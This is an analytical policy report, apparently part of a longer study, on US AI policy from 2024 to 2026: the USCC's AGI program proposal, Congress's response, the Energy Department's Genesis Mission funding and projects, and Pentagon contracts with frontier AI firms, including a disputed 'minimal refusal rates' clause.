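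Lovely's other arguments are weaker. He cited China's 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030 and set a target for the size of its AI industry. The plan reads like industrial policy, but it predates the current generation of AI, and no government would announce a secret program in it. Lovely himself cautioned against taking official statements at face value. He also found technical mistakes, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3". These suggest that no AI specialist checked the draft, but they aren't evidence about China's intentions. Finally, he compared the claim about AGI to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. Later intelligence disproved the missile gap, whereas the claim about AGI was only unsupported in 2024.

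Kuiken's argument for the program did not require proof that China was racing to build AGI. He told Axios that when he proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, he warned them to assume that China could surprise them at any time and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to notice first. He said AGI was where "everyone is headed" and the United States had to be the first mover. When Axios raised the danger of people losing control of such a system, he acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government.

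The argument is that if coming second would be ruinous, a government should act before it has proof, as the United States did when it feared a German bomb without knowing how far German scientists had got. This is reasonable, but it depends on coming second being ruinous. The chapter's opening supports that premise with one sentence, which claims that whichever country leads in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, will tip the balance of power in its favor. The commissioners applied that sentence to a group of technologies that included batteries. The argument also overlooks that an American declaration of a race would give Chinese leaders a reason to start one.

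In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came closer to the best American ones than many people in Washington had expected. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was helpful because the new administration was considering tighter export controls. The release supported Kuiken's warning about how close a competitor China was, but it didn't show that the Chinese state was running a crash program, since DeepSeek was a private company that published its model for anyone to download.

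In March 2026 the commission's own staff described a quite different Chinese strategy. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its subject is the spread of open models through Chinese factories. Because these models need less computing power to run, the staff argued, China can collect industrial data on a large scale without the newest chips. Even successful controls on training chips might therefore fail to stop China from building an advantage based on its manufacturing. Much of this argument resembles Jeffrey Ding's. The paper doesn't rule out a secret AGI effort, but it makes such an effort look less central to Chinese policy than Helberg implied.

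### The commission's later reports

None of the ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2025, calls for an AGI program. Eight of the 12 commissioners who approved it, including Kuiken, had also approved the 2024 report.

The commissioners did propose another race, toward quantum computers. They asked Congress to adopt a "Quantum First" goal for 2030 and to provide "significant funding", again without a figure. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with this proposal. The supporting argument was better than the one for AGI a year before, which had given readers only the word "racing". The commissioners named a specific danger, that a quantum computer could break the encryption that the world's communications rely on. They also said openly that their recommendation presumed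 China was racing for such a machine and probably hiding its best work, so readers could judge that presumption for themselves.

In the same passage, the commissioners wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology "(and artificial intelligence)" will gain an advantage in intelligence and targeting that will probably last. That is close to the superweapon view, so they still held that belief after dropping the program. For biology, the same 12 commissioners asked Congress for the opposite approach. They called it a future "general-purpose technology" and proposed standards, loans and steady federal purchases to spread it.

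The second of the ten key recommendations in 2025 is secret, and the public text says only that it concerns advanced technology competition between the United States and China. The commissioners may have moved the AGI proposal there, or the item may deal with something else, such as chip smuggling. The published list therefore shows only that AGI is no longer the commission's first public recommendation.

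By November 2026 the two commissioners who had defended the program to Axios were running the commission, Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to finished models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI program. It describes two main proposals on AI:

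- Chinese open-weight models would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited authorization before Americans could use them for specified purposes, such as running critical infrastructure or handling sensitive personal data.
- Companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not take manufacturing capacity that the United States needed, including capacity for high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

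The export proposal and the DX rating both concern who gets scarce components first. In 2024 the commissioners wanted American AI to go ahead of every other customer, but in 2026 they wanted to keep Chinese customers from going ahead of American ones. On its own, the certificate would permit sales to China whenever there was capacity to spare, whereas someone who expected the chips to produce a decisive weapon would want a ban.

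### What Congress did

Congress does not appear to have created the program, and no appropriation for it is publicly known. Axios reported in early 2025 that Congress was mostly occupied with reconciliation, the procedure for passing a large tax and spending bill by a simple majority in the Senate, and that work on specific legislation would probably pick up later.

Congress came closest to addressing AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defense policy, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study how AI might develop toward AGI, assess what adversaries are doing to pursue it, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and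 oversee systems more advanced than today's. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

Congress took AGI seriously enough to write it into law and assign two of the Pentagon's most senior officials to it, but it did not tell them to build anything. A legislator could support a planning committee because they expect a superweapon and want a plan first, or because they think AGI is a remote possibility worth monitoring. The committee's report should help distinguish these views. Proposals for secure computing sites or a government-run training effort would point toward the superweapon view, while advice on buying and testing commercial models would not. The deadline falls in 2027, so the lack of published findings in 2026 is not evidence either way.

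Two House committees raised a different concern in a joint report on Chinese AI models in November 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the foreword, the two chairmen compared the situation to the earlier one with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to deal with the result.

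That comparison is about dependence on a supplier. The chairmen worried that Chinese AI would spread through the American economy as ordinary software, and their first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". They had identified a gap in open-weight models, so filling it would mean publishing good American models at a low price, which is hard to combine with Manhattan Project secrecy.

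### Interpreting the inaction

Congress did act on another recommendation in the 2024 report when enough members supported it. The report's second recommendation was to end duty-free entry for parcels worth less than $800, and in July 2025, within eight months, Congress voted to do that from 2027. Many other people had campaigned against the exemption, so the commission was not solely responsible.

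No majority, then, appears to have been eager to spend heavily on a public AGI program in 2025 or 2026. This does not show that members had considered the superweapon view and rejected it, since Congress does not seem to have voted on the proposal and nobody had to take a position. Members could also have accepted the recommendation in full and still thought public money unnecessary, because private investors were already paying for the largest models. That argument is a better answer to the commissioners, who had asked mainly for contracts and priority, than to Aschenbrenner, who wanted the government involved for security and control, which private investment does not supply.

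Congress can also fund secret programs through the classified part of the defense budget. It could hide a few billion dollars there, but hardly the cost of a full Manhattan Project.

The lack of a DX rating is in some ways stronger evidence than the lack of money. The defense secretary can grant one without a new law and at almost no cost to the Treasury, yet neither Biden's Pentagon nor Trump's appears to have granted one for AI. Either administration could have rated a single defined project, such as one data center for classified work, instead of the commissioners' vague "ecosystem". An official who feared losing a race by a few months would have had good reason to do so, unless the companies were already getting their equipment fast enough without a rating.

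## The Genesis Mission: mandate, budget and first-year results

A year after the USCC's proposal, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The comparison has some historical basis, since the Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of that project. But Trump told the department to speed up "the application of AI" to scientific discovery, not to build AGI.

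### What the order requires

The Energy Department has to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system that offers researchers supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. It also has to name at least 20 scientific problems for researchers to tackle with the platform. Trump wanted the list to cover fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors.

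The order sets deadlines in days, which translate into these dates:

| Days after signing | Date | Task for the energy secretary |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 challenges |
| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers available to the mission |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review the laboratories able to run AI-directed experiments |
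| 270 | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| One year | 24 November 2026 | Send the president the first annual report |

Trump made six of the order's instructions, including the one for the August demonstration, "subject to available appropriations," and then applied the same condition to the whole order. The department could therefore meet its obligations with whatever money Congress had given it.

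Two requirements come closest to AGI. The platform must have computers capable of large-scale model training and offer AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on AI that does research, but he means research on AI itself, whereas Trump asked for "domain-specific" models, trained on data from a particular field such as materials science. The department could later use the same computers to train a general model, although Trump did not tell it to.

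He told the department to write clear policies on licensing, trade secrets and commercializing inventions, so he expected outsiders to profit from the results. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that teams typically keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets the right to use it. He also required strict vetting of users and a search for opportunities to work with foreign scientists. In June 2026 the department agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). A government can vet users and share results with an ally under either view of AI, but letting companies own the inventions fits the general-purpose view better.

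Biden's Energy Department had already proposed a similar program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology, but it never got beyond planning, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the science policy think tank IFP.

### The money

The large sums officials have cited for Genesis are of different kinds. A request is the president's proposal, a commitment is a promise by an agency or a company, and an award is money the department has agreed to give a particular team. Only an appropriation is money Congress has approved.

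| Date | Amount | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Awards, mostly from existing appropriations | The platform and scientific AI models |
| March 2026 | $293 million | Call for proposals; selections in July and October | Research on the challenges |
| April 2026 | $1.2 billion | Request, to reuse money voted for hydrogen projects | A new AI and quantum office, mainly for supercomputers |
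| July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 agencies | Research across the government |
| July to November 2026 | More than $800 million, later $2.5 billion | Commitments by partners, mostly in kind | Computing, access to models |
| November 2026 | At most about $467.8 million | Ceiling in a Senate committee's draft | Genesis work in three offices |
| Until 11 December 2026 | Fiscal 2026 levels | Temporary appropriation | The whole department |

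The department announced the $320 million a month after the order. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reported that the money went to the American Science Cloud, the Transformational AI Models Consortium and other projects. The cloud will connect data, models and computers across the national laboratories, and the consortium develops models for science. Most of the money for Genesis came from the department's regular annual budget, according to IFP. Some came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which Congress passed months before Genesis existed. That law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI-for-science work and gave $115 million to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear arsenal. Those two sums are the closest Genesis has to a dedicated appropriation.

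In March 2026, six existing Department of Energy offices, including those for nuclear energy and environmental cleanup, jointly invited research teams to apply for the $293 million, according to the department's notice, *The Genesis Mission*. A Phase I award would be worth $500,000 to $750,000. A Phase II award would be worth $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026) in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

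#### The $1.2 billion request

As IFP pointed out, Trump did not directly request money for Genesis in his fiscal 2027 budget. He requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would coordinate the mission. According to *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (Zhang, 2026), the office would support three AI supercomputers, Lux, Equinox and Solstice, at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, and would begin new work on quantum computing. The Department of Energy is building Lux with AMD and the other two with Oracle and Nvidia, according to the department's slides (2026).

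The $1.2 billion was also existing money, which Trump wanted to redirect from hydrogen fuel hubs. Congress had approved it under Biden in the 2021 infrastructure law. The wider request for energy and water programs used $4.9 billion of the same law's unspent money as an offset, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

Trump asked for $59.3 billion for the whole Energy Department, 21 percent more than in 2026, according to the same analysis. Yet he also proposed a 21 percent cut to the non-defense energy programs in the same bill, according to APPA, the association of publicly owned electric utilities. The increase must therefore have been on the defense side, which consists mostly of nuclear weapons work and the cleanup of old weapons sites. The administration proposed to pay for the AI office with leftover hydrogen money, though it might have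 moved some of the defense increase to AI if it had expected AI to be the next decisive weapon.

The House Appropriations Committee passed its version of the bill 34 to 25 on 20 May, without money for the new office. By late November both chambers had rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Members may have wanted to protect the hydrogen hubs or disliked creating an office, so the rejection does not show that they oppose Genesis. Carl Coe, the department's chief of staff, told FedScoop in April that "real fiscal hawks" in both parties supported the mission.

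#### The $5 billion from other agencies

On 22 July 2026 Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to Genesis. MeriTalk reported that more than 15 agencies took part, including the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services. They are to contribute research funds, data, computing resources and facilities to a new set of challenges.

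Neither MeriTalk nor FedScoop reported how much of the $5 billion is new. It cannot include 2027 funding approved by Congress for Genesis, because Congress had not passed a 2027 budget. The health and defense departments each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research, so they could probably reach a large total by counting work they had already planned. Most of the $5 billion is therefore probably existing research money that agencies have assigned to the mission. This can still change what scientists do if agencies actually move money between projects, but it adds little to total federal spending.

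#### The $2.5 billion from industry

The Department of Energy announced more than $800 million in partner commitments on the day of Kratsios's testimony, according to its program page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), which it keeps up to date. By November the total was $2.5 billion. Companies are giving computing time, access to models, and tokens, the units of text by which they bill customers for using a model. A company can value its tokens at the price it charges customers, which may be well above what they cost to produce, so the total is not comparable with $2.5 billion in cash.

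The companies belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, which grew from at least 24 members in the summer, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, to about 70 by November. In return, members get access to the department's data, expertise and facilities. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs Genesis, told staff at a town hall that the laboratories did not have enough computing capacity for the mission and would have to expand it with outside partners, the American Institute of Physics reported. The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, but in Genesis the companies own most of the advanced AI and lend some of it to the government's scientists.

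#### The Senate draft and the deadline of 11 December

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published the last five of its draft 2027 spending bills on 16 November. The energy and water draft would give the Energy Department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. It recommends a ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis across three offices, according to FedScoop. That is less than 1 percent of the department's total. The department could spend less than the ceiling, and the money would come from within the offices' budgets.

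Trump's $1.2 billion request was mainly for supercomputers and quantum work, whereas the $467.8 million ceiling applies to Genesis work in general, so the difference also should not be read as a cut. But if the draft became law, it would be the first time Congress had set an amount for the mission by name.

The energy bill had not become law by late November. Congress had passed none of its regular 2027 spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and a stopgap that Trump signed on 2 September funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites the Congressional Research Service. Until then the Energy Department and its laboratories operate at 2026 funding levels. Members of Congress were due back with less than two weeks to agree. In October Representative Chuck Fleischmann predicted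 that the energy bill would pass in time.

If Congress extends the stopgap instead, Genesis will continue on 2026 funding. That would delay its expansion but not stop it, because the department paid for the first awards the same way.

The government has not published a total cost for the mission. Coe told FedScoop that the department needed "a lot more" and that it had been hard to define how much. Gil told FedScoop in November that funding limited the mission, and that it could not succeed on the intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He had earlier told Axios that he wanted more money for research and a bipartisan law to make the mission permanent. Gil's requests are those of an official trying to build a lasting research program. If Trump had believed in a race for a superweapon, he would probably have named a sum and demanded it from Congress, but the budget that followed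 his order did not request money for Genesis by name.

### What the department did in the first year

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks for the $293 million, at least twice as many as for any comparable call it had made. On 22 July it selected 278 projects, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to speed up the design, construction and operation of nuclear plants. In a note under the announcement, the department warned that selecting a project did not commit it to provide money and that it could still withdraw.

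On 8 October the Department of Energy added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, bringing the portfolio to 297 projects, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). If the Phase I awards were all within the advertised range, the projects together are worth an estimated $360 million to $430 million over their lifetimes, somewhat more than the $293 million in the original call. The estimate excludes one Phase II project of unknown size.

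The department now calls all of this super intelligence, as Trump's order of September 2026 requires. The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet describes the 2025 order as an order to harness "Super Intelligence", although Trump wrote "artificial intelligence" in it. None of the 12 Phase II teams is building a general model. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion power, will build a computer replica of its test reactor. A team from the University of California San Diego will enlarge a database of RNA structures fivefold. Others will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy, design enzymes, and look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. Two projects come closest to AI that improves computing itself. One at Argonne will use AI to write and check software for supercomputers,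 and one at Fermilab aims to shorten the design of specialized chips from months to minutes.

There is only indirect evidence that the department met the August deadline for the platform. In July it promised the selected teams access to the platform, including AI agents, industry models and supercomputers, and FedScoop reported that it had unveiled the platform within the year. But the order asked for a demonstration on at least one challenge, and giving teams access does not meet that requirement. Lux, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge, also came online in less than a year, without the $1.2 billion that Trump had requested partly to support it.

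Gil told FedScoop that researchers had prepared hundreds of datasets for AI but that "a huge amount of effort" remained. A public dataset may still be useless for training if, for example, each laboratory recorded its measurements in its own format. Many scientific instruments also need upgrades before they can feed data to the platform. Preparing data and upgrading instruments usually take years.

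The department has also been expanding the mission. In August it invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, and in September it opened a $215 million push for quantum computers that scientists can use by 2028. In October it announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

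#### One goal or 33

The wartime project had one goal, as IFP observed, whereas Genesis had 26 challenges in its first months and now has 33. They range from predicting the country's water supply to cutting the cost of buildings. IFP found that most of the original 26 came from research already under way at the national laboratories, and that the March call covered 21 areas that did not fully match the list. It advised the department to choose a handful and set targets Congress could check. A few challenges already have such targets. For example, the nuclear energy challenge aims to halve reactor construction time and cut operating costs by more than half.

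The department also has political reasons not to choose. Each laboratory works on different problems, and senators may not support a program that leaves out their state's laboratory. Gil has a better chance of getting his bipartisan law with projects in all 50 states than with one secret site in New Mexico.

Speaking in Chicago in November, Gil applied the mission's goal of doubling scientific productivity within a decade to all of the country's research spending, which he put at $1 trillion a year. He and the laboratory directors with him declined to define success by a single outcome, which makes the mission hard to judge. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew whether they had succeeded once they tested the first bomb, but economists do not agree on how to measure research productivity. Even if it doubled by 2035, the cause might be commercial AI that scientists bought themselves.

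The anniversary fact sheet's headline results are 297 projects, 369 institutions, $2.5 billion in pledged tools and computing, and one supercomputer. Gil's staff organized this large program quickly, in a department that had recently lost many employees. The results don't include evidence that AI has made science faster, which would be unfair to expect yet because most teams had been working for four months at most.

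### The weapons work

IFP placed six of the original 26 challenges under national security, and five of those concern nuclear weapons or materials. In one, researchers will build a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a computer model of the weapons complex meant to shorten the cycle between designing and producing new weapons. Another uses AI to develop and certify materials for the arsenal. Three more concern the detection of nuclear threats, the spread of nuclear materials and the tracing of their origin. The sixth is about critical minerals. The wider set of challenges in July added a project in which the Defense Department and the NNSA will use AI agents and simulation to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons.

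In this work AI is a tool for making weapons that the United States already knows how to make. If an engineer can check a warhead part in a week instead of a year, the laboratory becomes more productive, but the warhead does not become more powerful. The general-purpose view would predict this, since the electric motor also made weapons factories more productive. The superweapon view would predict work on an AI system that could decide a war by itself, but no published challenge describes one. The NNSA could be doing classified work beyond the list, and there is little public detail about the $115 million that Congress gave it for AI in 2025. But that sum is too small to pay for a secret program to train a frontier model and build the data centers for it.

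Gil has sometimes sounded closer to the superweapon view than his projects are. At an event in Washington in April 2026 he warned of strategic surprise by competitors, "namely China", and of advances that a country might be unable to recover from. "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time", he said, according to Liu. In November he called Genesis "a decade-long endeavor". He could sincerely hold both views if he thinks the country must start at once on something slow. But a ten-year plan would not satisfy someone who expected a decisive weapon by 2028.

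### Cuts to the science agencies

While Trump promoted Genesis, he proposed large cuts to the agencies that pay for most of the underlying science. The Energy Department's Office of Science, the country's largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, would fall from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion in 2027, or 13 percent. The Department of Energy's *Science FY 2027 Congressional Justification* has the figures for its main programs:

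| Program | 2026, enacted ($ million) | 2027, requested ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and environmental research | 854 | 396 | -54% |
| Basic energy sciences | 2,528 | 2,146 | -15% |
| High energy physics | 1,235 | 1,120 | -9% |
| Nuclear physics | 866 | 791 | -9% |
| Fusion | 806 | 755 | -6% |
| Advanced scientific computing | 1,116 | 1,104 | -1% |

In the same document, the department calls AI a "primary focus" of the office, particularly through Genesis. The budget for advanced scientific computing, which pays for much of the AI work, would fall by only 1 percent. Within that budget, however, the department would cut fundamental research in computer science by 40 percent and in applied mathematics by 21 percent, according to AAU, an association of leading research universities. These two fields produced much of the theory behind modern AI.

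The proposal would cut the NSF's budget even more deeply, by 55 percent, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. That reduction is about 16 times the $293 million call. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under Biden, told Liu that the Genesis money was good but could not replace the NSF, which had funded research that led to today's AI. An NSF representative replied that the two agencies' work was complementary.

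Liu also quoted a University of North Carolina researcher who said a lack of funding had limited his department to recruiting three graduate researchers a year. That limit began in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so it is weak evidence about Trump's cuts, but it suggests that some universities were already short of money.

Congress has not accepted these proposals so far. According to the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget Request Overview*, Trump requested $7.09 billion for the Office of Science the year before, a cut of almost 14 percent. Congress voted $8.25 billion. The proposed cuts are therefore a better guide to what the White House wants than to what scientists will receive. They fit neither view of AI well. An administration that wanted to spread AI through the economy would protect the universities that train people to use it. One that expected a superweapon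 might sacrifice other science to pay for AI, but the savings in this budget were not going to Genesis, whose new office was to be paid for with hydrogen funds. Cutting civilian research seems to be a separate policy that the administration has not reconciled with its AI policy.

Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the House science committee's energy subcommittee, made a similar complaint early on. She was enthusiastic about Genesis but said the administration had ended billions of dollars in grants and "fired world-class scientists", according to AIP.

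### Has Genesis taken money from other research?

Even if Congress keeps the total steady, the department can shift money within it. Scientists started to worry about this when the department created its AI and fusion offices in late 2025, and the journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that the offices would be carved out of the Office of Science. By April 2026 the department had announced no plan to move programs, according to Zhang, but it intended to merge its high energy and nuclear physics divisions.

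That month, a company blog post, *The DOE Is Going All-In on AI* (Almeida, 2026), made a more specific accusation. It claimed that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories had learned in March that their programs would lose about a third of their 2026 funding, which the department was redirecting to Genesis. A company blog is a weak source for such a claim, and the published budget neither confirms nor refutes it. Congress increased nuclear physics funding from $826 million in 2025 to $866 million in 2026, but the total does not show how the department divided the money between AI projects and ordinary grants.

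According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. He has also pointed to the office's growth. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* reports that under his leadership the Office of Science reached $8.4 billion in funding, and its ten laboratories had a record operating budget of $9.8 billion and a record 28,445 staff. The $8.4 billion is slightly above the enacted figure, perhaps because it includes special funds such as the $150 million from the 2025 law.

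The complaint is about how the department divides its money, so record totals do not answer it. FedScoop reported that Gil said earlier in the year that the department was using its 2026 appropriation to start many of the Genesis efforts. Money from that appropriation spent on Genesis projects is unavailable for other projects. But if IFP is right that the challenges grew largely out of existing research, some teams may be doing much the same work under a new heading, in which case little money has moved. Gil and his critics could both be partly right, depending on the program. AAU also calculated that funding for fundamental research at the office fell by $200 million, or 5 percent, over the last three years, so part of the squeeze on physicists began before Genesis.

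The dispute has reached the 2027 spending bills. In November, *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the campaign group Stand Up for Science Foundation, warned that both the funding levels and the language barring agencies from redirecting research money remained unsettled. A published account of what each physics program spent on ordinary grants in 2025 and 2026, with the Genesis awards listed separately, would show who is right.

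## Defense Department contracts with frontier AI companies

The Energy Department mostly borrowed AI from companies for the Genesis Mission, but the Defense Department signed contracts to pay for it. In June and July 2025 it announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* put the total at as much as $800 million. At signing, the department had committed to pay the four companies just under $8 million in total.

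### The awards of June and July 2025

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists a $200 million "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement" between the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and OpenAI. OpenAI was to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for warfighting and "enterprise" (administrative) work by July 2026. The CDAO obligated $1,999,998 from research funds.

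The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) has three more entries with almost the same wording and the same two sums, for Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC. xAI almost certainly signed as AIQ Phase. xAI announced an award of up to $200 million that day, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025), and CDAO (2025) named it alongside the other three companies.

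Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes a prototype other transaction agreement as a binding but flexible instrument that lets the Pentagon fund new technology without following all the regulations for traditional contracts. Under a fixed-amount agreement, the company earns agreed sums for agreed results, whatever its costs. One expert criticized this flexibility, telling the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that these agreements are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

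The word "prototype" also matters because the Pentagon may give a company a production contract without another competition if the company won its prototype agreement in a competition and completes the work. The Navy used this exception on the same day as the OpenAI notice, when it gave Booz Allen Hamilton a contract of up to $96 million for wireless networks. Federal records list the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google awards as competed, so a successful prototype could lead to a much larger sale with no rival bidder.

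### Ceiling, obligation and payment

A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, but it doesn't have to spend that much. An obligation is a legal promise to pay a particular sum, though the government can take back part of it if the work costs less than expected or stops early. A payment happens when the Treasury sends the money, usually after the company has delivered something. Headlines about defense contracts tend to use the ceiling because it is the largest of these figures.

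The figures can differ widely, as they do for the OpenAI award. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal spending record filed under the award's official number, gives the award's status as of 31 March 2026.

| OpenAI's 2025 agreement | Amount | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling announced on 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | 100% |
| Obligated at signing | $1,999,998 | 1% |
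| Total obligated by 31 March 2026 | About $2.0 million | 1% |
| Paid | Not shown in HigherGov's copy | |

The spending record lists the agreement's possible value as $1,999,999, not $200 million. That is one dollar more than at signing, and the record lists the award as fully funded. The $200 million probably leaves room for later projects, each of which the two sides would have to negotiate and fund separately. But the Pentagon extended the end date by a year, to June 2027, so it had not given up on the agreement.

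A small first obligation is normal for a defense contract. On the day of the OpenAI award, the Air Force signed a contract worth up to $2.18 billion to replace the electronics in its T-6A training aircraft and obligated $8.8 million, or 0.4 percent. But that work is due to last until 2034, while OpenAI's original agreement was to end after about a year. By March 2026, three-quarters of that year had passed, and the Pentagon had obligated no more than the initial 1 percent of the OpenAI agreement's maximum value.

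The records for the other companies are older. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590013* list $1,999,998 each for Anthropic and Google, respectively, as of August 2025. In February 2026 the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract, which Fortune (2026) described as worth $200 million. Unless the Pentagon had added money since August, Anthropic lost the chance to earn most of that sum, but the Pentagon had never promised it.

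### What the Pentagon bought

The phrase "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" could mean that the Pentagon was paying for access to existing models, for tools adapted to military work, or for the development of new frontier models. The department's announcement makes the last of these unlikely. CDAO said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning tasks that AI agents carry out, and described the department's approach as "commercial-first". It also listed several other ways military staff could already use commercial models, including a workspace run by the Army.

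The companies described their awards in similar terms. OpenAI called its contract a pilot program to find out how frontier AI could transform the department's administrative operations. Jim Kelly, the Google vice president who announced its award, offered Google's cloud and AI products (Kelly 2025). Anthropic mentioned its existing Claude Gov models. Two million dollars would pay for only a tiny part of training a frontier model, though it can pay a small team of engineers for about a year.

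A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept, analyzed the papers and showed that the companies had agreed to build prototypes, not just sell licences. The prototypes would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with intended uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and combat. All four agreements also provide for the company and the department to share information with each other. Biddle reported that the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the military now uses on classified networks.

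The four agreements are therefore best described as purchases of adapted tools. One disputed clause shows how far the Pentagon wanted the adaptation to go. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement that called for a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, showed that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version with the same number, P00003.

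OpenAI said the released text was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that the department had removed it. The Pentagon also denied that the final agreement contained it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those released was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The public evidence does not show which text is final. But OpenAI says the department proposed the clause, so under both accounts the Pentagon wanted an existing model that refused its orders less often.

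### Agreements for classified networks

The 2025 agreements covered prototypes. In 2026 the Pentagon signed new agreements to put commercial models on its classified networks. Until then it had relied on Anthropic's Claude for classified work, partly through Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining and analyzing battlefield data. After a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to its competitors.

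OpenAI reached its classified agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, and xAI also made a deal to run its Grok chatbot on classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. OpenAI amended its agreement within days after public criticism. The new language bars intentional use for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* adds that the ban covers tracking people with personal data bought from commercial suppliers.

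On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* lists SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some were included mainly for their chips or cloud computing. The tools are for "lawful operational use", which leaves the limits mostly to existing law.

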